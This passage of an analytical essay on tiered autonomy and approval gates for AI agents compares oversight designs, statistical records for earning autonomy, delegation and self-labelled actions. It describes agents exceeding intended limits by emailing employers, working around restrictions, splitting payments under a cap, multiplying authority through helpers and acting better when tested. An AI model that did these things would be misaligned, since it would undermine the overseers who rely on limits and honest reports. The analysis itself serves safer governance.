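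Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) instead uses tiers to decide who may access an AI system. It rates a system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, and the highest rating determines the tier. Agent schemes could borrow this rule to avoid the fault in Canada's points total, where low scores on other questions can offset the score for a potentially fatal effect.

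### How the designs compare

The table shows how far each design avoids five faults that make thresholds for single tasks unreliable:

| What sets the tier | Unclear unit | Vague significance | Nominal review | Tasks that change after approval | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's role | Remains at level 4 | Remains at level 4 | Remains | Remains | Remains at level 4 |
| Risk and reversibility | Remains | Remains | Remains | Reduced by repeating the assessment | Reduced if the mistake looks unusual |
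| The organisation's permission | Reduced by assessing the whole system | Remains | Remains | Reduced if someone lowers the level | Reduced, since a low level limits the damage |
| Limits on authority | Reduced by totals | Avoided for what the limits measure | Avoided where no approval is needed | Reduced if someone records the change | Reduced by denying unlisted actions |
| The type of task | Remains, but someone must define it | Remains | Reduced by measuring reviewers | Reduced by repeated checks | Reduced by overlapping tiers |

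Authority limits do best because they rely on things software can count or block, rather than on a judgement about significance. They also avoid nominal review, because actions within the limits need no review. Above $20,000, the trading agent still needs a person's approval, and that person can be as careless as any other reviewer.

Measuring reviewers is the only remedy in the table that directly addresses careless review. A company could add it to any of the other designs by planting errors for reviewers to catch.

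### Autonomy earned by a good record

An employer usually gives new staff easy work and trusts them with more as they prove themselves. An organisation could do the same with an agent by relaxing approval requirements after a long run without failures. How far it should relax them depends on what the run shows about the agent.

If an agent fails at a rate f, and its actions are independent of one another, the chance of n actions without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

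f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 1,000 clean actions, the upper bound on an agent's failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. A higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. This seems like a good reason to promote the agent.

But suppose only eight of those actions were irreversible, the same 0.8 per cent share that Anthropic found among its business customers' tool calls. Eight clean actions give a much weaker bound:

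| Clean record | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 0.3% |
| The 992 reversible actions | 0.3% |
| The 8 irreversible actions | 31% |

The agent probably fails at far fewer than 31 per cent of its irreversible actions, but we can't rule out a rate that high from its record. The difference could easily change whether a company should let the agent act alone. Suppose a wrong refund costs £400 and asking a person costs £3. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, the expected loss is £1.20, so the agent should act alone. At 31 per cent, the expected loss is about £125, so it should ask.

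The agent would need to complete 299 irreversible actions without a failure to bring the bound for such actions below 1 per cent. With eight irreversible actions in every 1,000, that takes about 37,000 actions in total, or just over three years at 1,000 a month. The supplier will almost certainly have replaced the model by then. Shajari points out that a test of one version of an agent remains genuine evidence after an update but may no longer apply to the new version. The same is true if the agent has changed its own memory or skills. A company that restarts its count after every update may never reach 299, but if it keeps counting, it relies partly on the record of a different system.

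A clean record may also contain failures that nobody noticed. If people notice only 40 per cent of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for all 1,000 actions rises from 0.3 to about 0.75 per cent. The true figure could be much worse for actions that affect strangers, who may not know whom to tell.

The company can address much of this. It can test the agent on 1,000 irreversible actions in a simulated payment system within days, rather than wait for them to come up. It can also keep a separate record for each type of task, which Shajari recommends over a single trust score. A trading agent could then earn the right to make small trades in shares that are easy to sell, and still have no right to borrow or transfer money. In Shajari's proposal, the agent can ask for more authority but can't decide whether the evidence is good enough.

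Keeping a separate record for each type of task requires more evidence. If 1,000 clean actions are spread evenly over 20 types, each type has only 50, and the bound on its failure rate is 5.8 per cent. Somebody also has to assign each action to a type. If the software files a payment to a new supplier under "routine invoices", hundreds of successful ordinary payments will count in favour of an action the agent has hardly tried.

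Simulation also has limits. Shajari notes that success with simulated trades is weak evidence of what will happen when a real order is only partly filled, or when the agent's own trading moves the price. The problem is more serious if an agent can recognise a test and behaves better in it, because even a thousand clean tests would then be poor evidence of how it behaves in real work. Shajari acknowledges that the proposed model doesn't account for this.

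A company can partly solve this by letting the agent propose actions on real cases while a person decides each one independently. The customers and amounts are real, so the agent has fewer clues that anyone is testing it. If 299 proposals in a row are right, the company has its 1 per cent bound on the error rate, at least for errors that the person would recognise. But it has to pay for 299 careful reviews for every type of task, and perhaps again after every update.

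Nobody seems to have shown yet that this kind of promotion works. Shajari's experiments covered an agent that regained authority after losing it, but not one that started with little authority and earned more.

### Agents that choose their own subtasks

Older automated systems performed steps their designers had chosen, but an advanced agent is given a goal and works out the steps itself. The person who sets the agent's level of autonomy therefore doesn't know what the agent will do at that level.

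Suppose a manager asks her recruitment agent to find the best twelve candidates and gives it permission to send email. The agent decides that references would improve its ranking and writes to the applicants' current employers. Some of those employers learn from the email that an employee wants to leave. The manager approved the goal and the use of email. She would never have approved contacting current employers, but it didn't occur to her to forbid it.

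At ExxonMobil's A4 level, people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps. Zheng and colleagues say that failures at that level come more often from mistakes in design or specification than in execution. A company can't solve this by writing longer instructions, because the agent may take steps that its managers didn't anticipate. The incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026 show that agents may also work around restrictions.

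A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Under Shajari's rule, the software would refuse any unlisted type of action, so the agent couldn't start buying background checks. But if the list included just "send email", the agent could still email employers. The list would also have to specify the recipients, for example by allowing messages only to the applicants.

### Agents that delegate

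An agent can also give part of its work to other agents. If an online shop's agent may refund £500 a day without asking, and it starts five helpers with copies of its permissions, they can refund £2,500 a day between them unless their refunds count toward a shared total.

Shajari's example limits allow the trading agent to delegate only to agents that carry out orders, and those agents can't delegate any further. This makes it easier to trace who authorised an order, but Shajari doesn't test the control. Shajari also leaves to future work the problem of several agents causing harm together when each acts within its authority. For example, one agent could collect customers' addresses and another could send files to an outside company, and together they could leak the whole customer list.

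Zheng and colleagues assess the combined system instead of its parts. In the sensor system, each helper is at C3, but together they find a gap, work out its cause and repair it, so the system is at C4. This works when the designers know which agents will take part. If an agent can recruit helpers while it works, the system that does the job may differ from the one reviewers assessed.

Levels defined by the user's role also become ambiguous, because Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the original request as the user, even if it is another AI agent. In one of their examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot becomes the user of a specialised medical agent. If the medical agent is at level 4, the chatbot could be its approver. That would fit their definition, but no person would have approved anything, and data-protection law requires a person.

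Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates, so that developers and other agents could check an agent's level before working with it. The main agent could learn from a certificate that a helper is designed to act without supervision, but not whether a particular request to that helper is consequential.

### Agents that help to classify their own actions

A gate relies on a description of what an agent is about to do, and the agent writes much of that description. It chooses the tool, fills in the amount and the recipient, and may label a payment "test" or a file "temporary". An agent that has misunderstood its task can mislabel an action without intending to deceive, for example by describing the only copy of a customer's records as a duplicate.

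Anthropic's auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, but the classifier still receives the inputs that the agent wrote.

Li and colleagues show why a better classifier may not be enough. If two runs of an agent leave identical records but only one has departed from its goal, no monitor or group of monitors that reads only those records can classify both correctly. They give the example of a reference in an academic paper, which can look perfect whether or not the cited work exists, so someone has to search for the work to find out.

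The practical remedy is to give the gate its own source of information. Before an agent deletes a "duplicate", the software could check that another copy exists. Before the agent pays an invoice, the software could match the account number against a supplier list that the agent can't edit. These checks work well for facts that a company has on record, but no record shows whether a one-line summary of a CV is fair.

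An agent that plans its own steps can also keep them below a limit by accident. If a £1,200 payment fails because the limit is £500, the agent may finish the job by making three smaller payments and describing each one accurately.

### The case for a coarse tier

Supporters of tiers can accept most of these objections and still argue that a rough tier is better than none. A company with 40 agents can't ask a lawyer about every action the agents take, but it can have a committee spend a day on each agent. In that day the committee can fill in questionnaires, talk to the people who will use the agent's work and look for effects on outsiders, none of which a gate can do in the seconds before a tool call.

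Simplicity also has some value. Zheng and colleagues chose five levels because lawyers, engineers and risk specialists all have to use them, and they warn that people may apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. They expect most of ExxonMobil's agents to stay between A1 and A3. A blunt rule that keeps an agent from running jobs on a production database will prevent some disasters, even if it blocks plenty of harmless work.

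Toh and Jain make a similarly modest case for their access tiers. They say the tiers won't eliminate misuse, but would let someone monitor the use of the most capable systems and withdraw access if necessary. A company that can lower an agent's level in a minute has a similar advantage over one that has to rebuild the agent first.

This argument is strongest when software enforces the tier. If an agent has no access to the payment system, it can't make a payment, whether or not anyone has classified payments correctly or is watching the agent. The argument is weaker when the tier only describes what people are expected to do. A company may worry less about an agent because it is labeled "advisory", even though staff follow its advice every time, and the label then makes the risk harder to notice.

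A company can start with the limits that require the least judgement. For example, it can easily decide that an agent that summarises CVs doesn't need to send email, even if it never settles whether summarising a CV is consequential.
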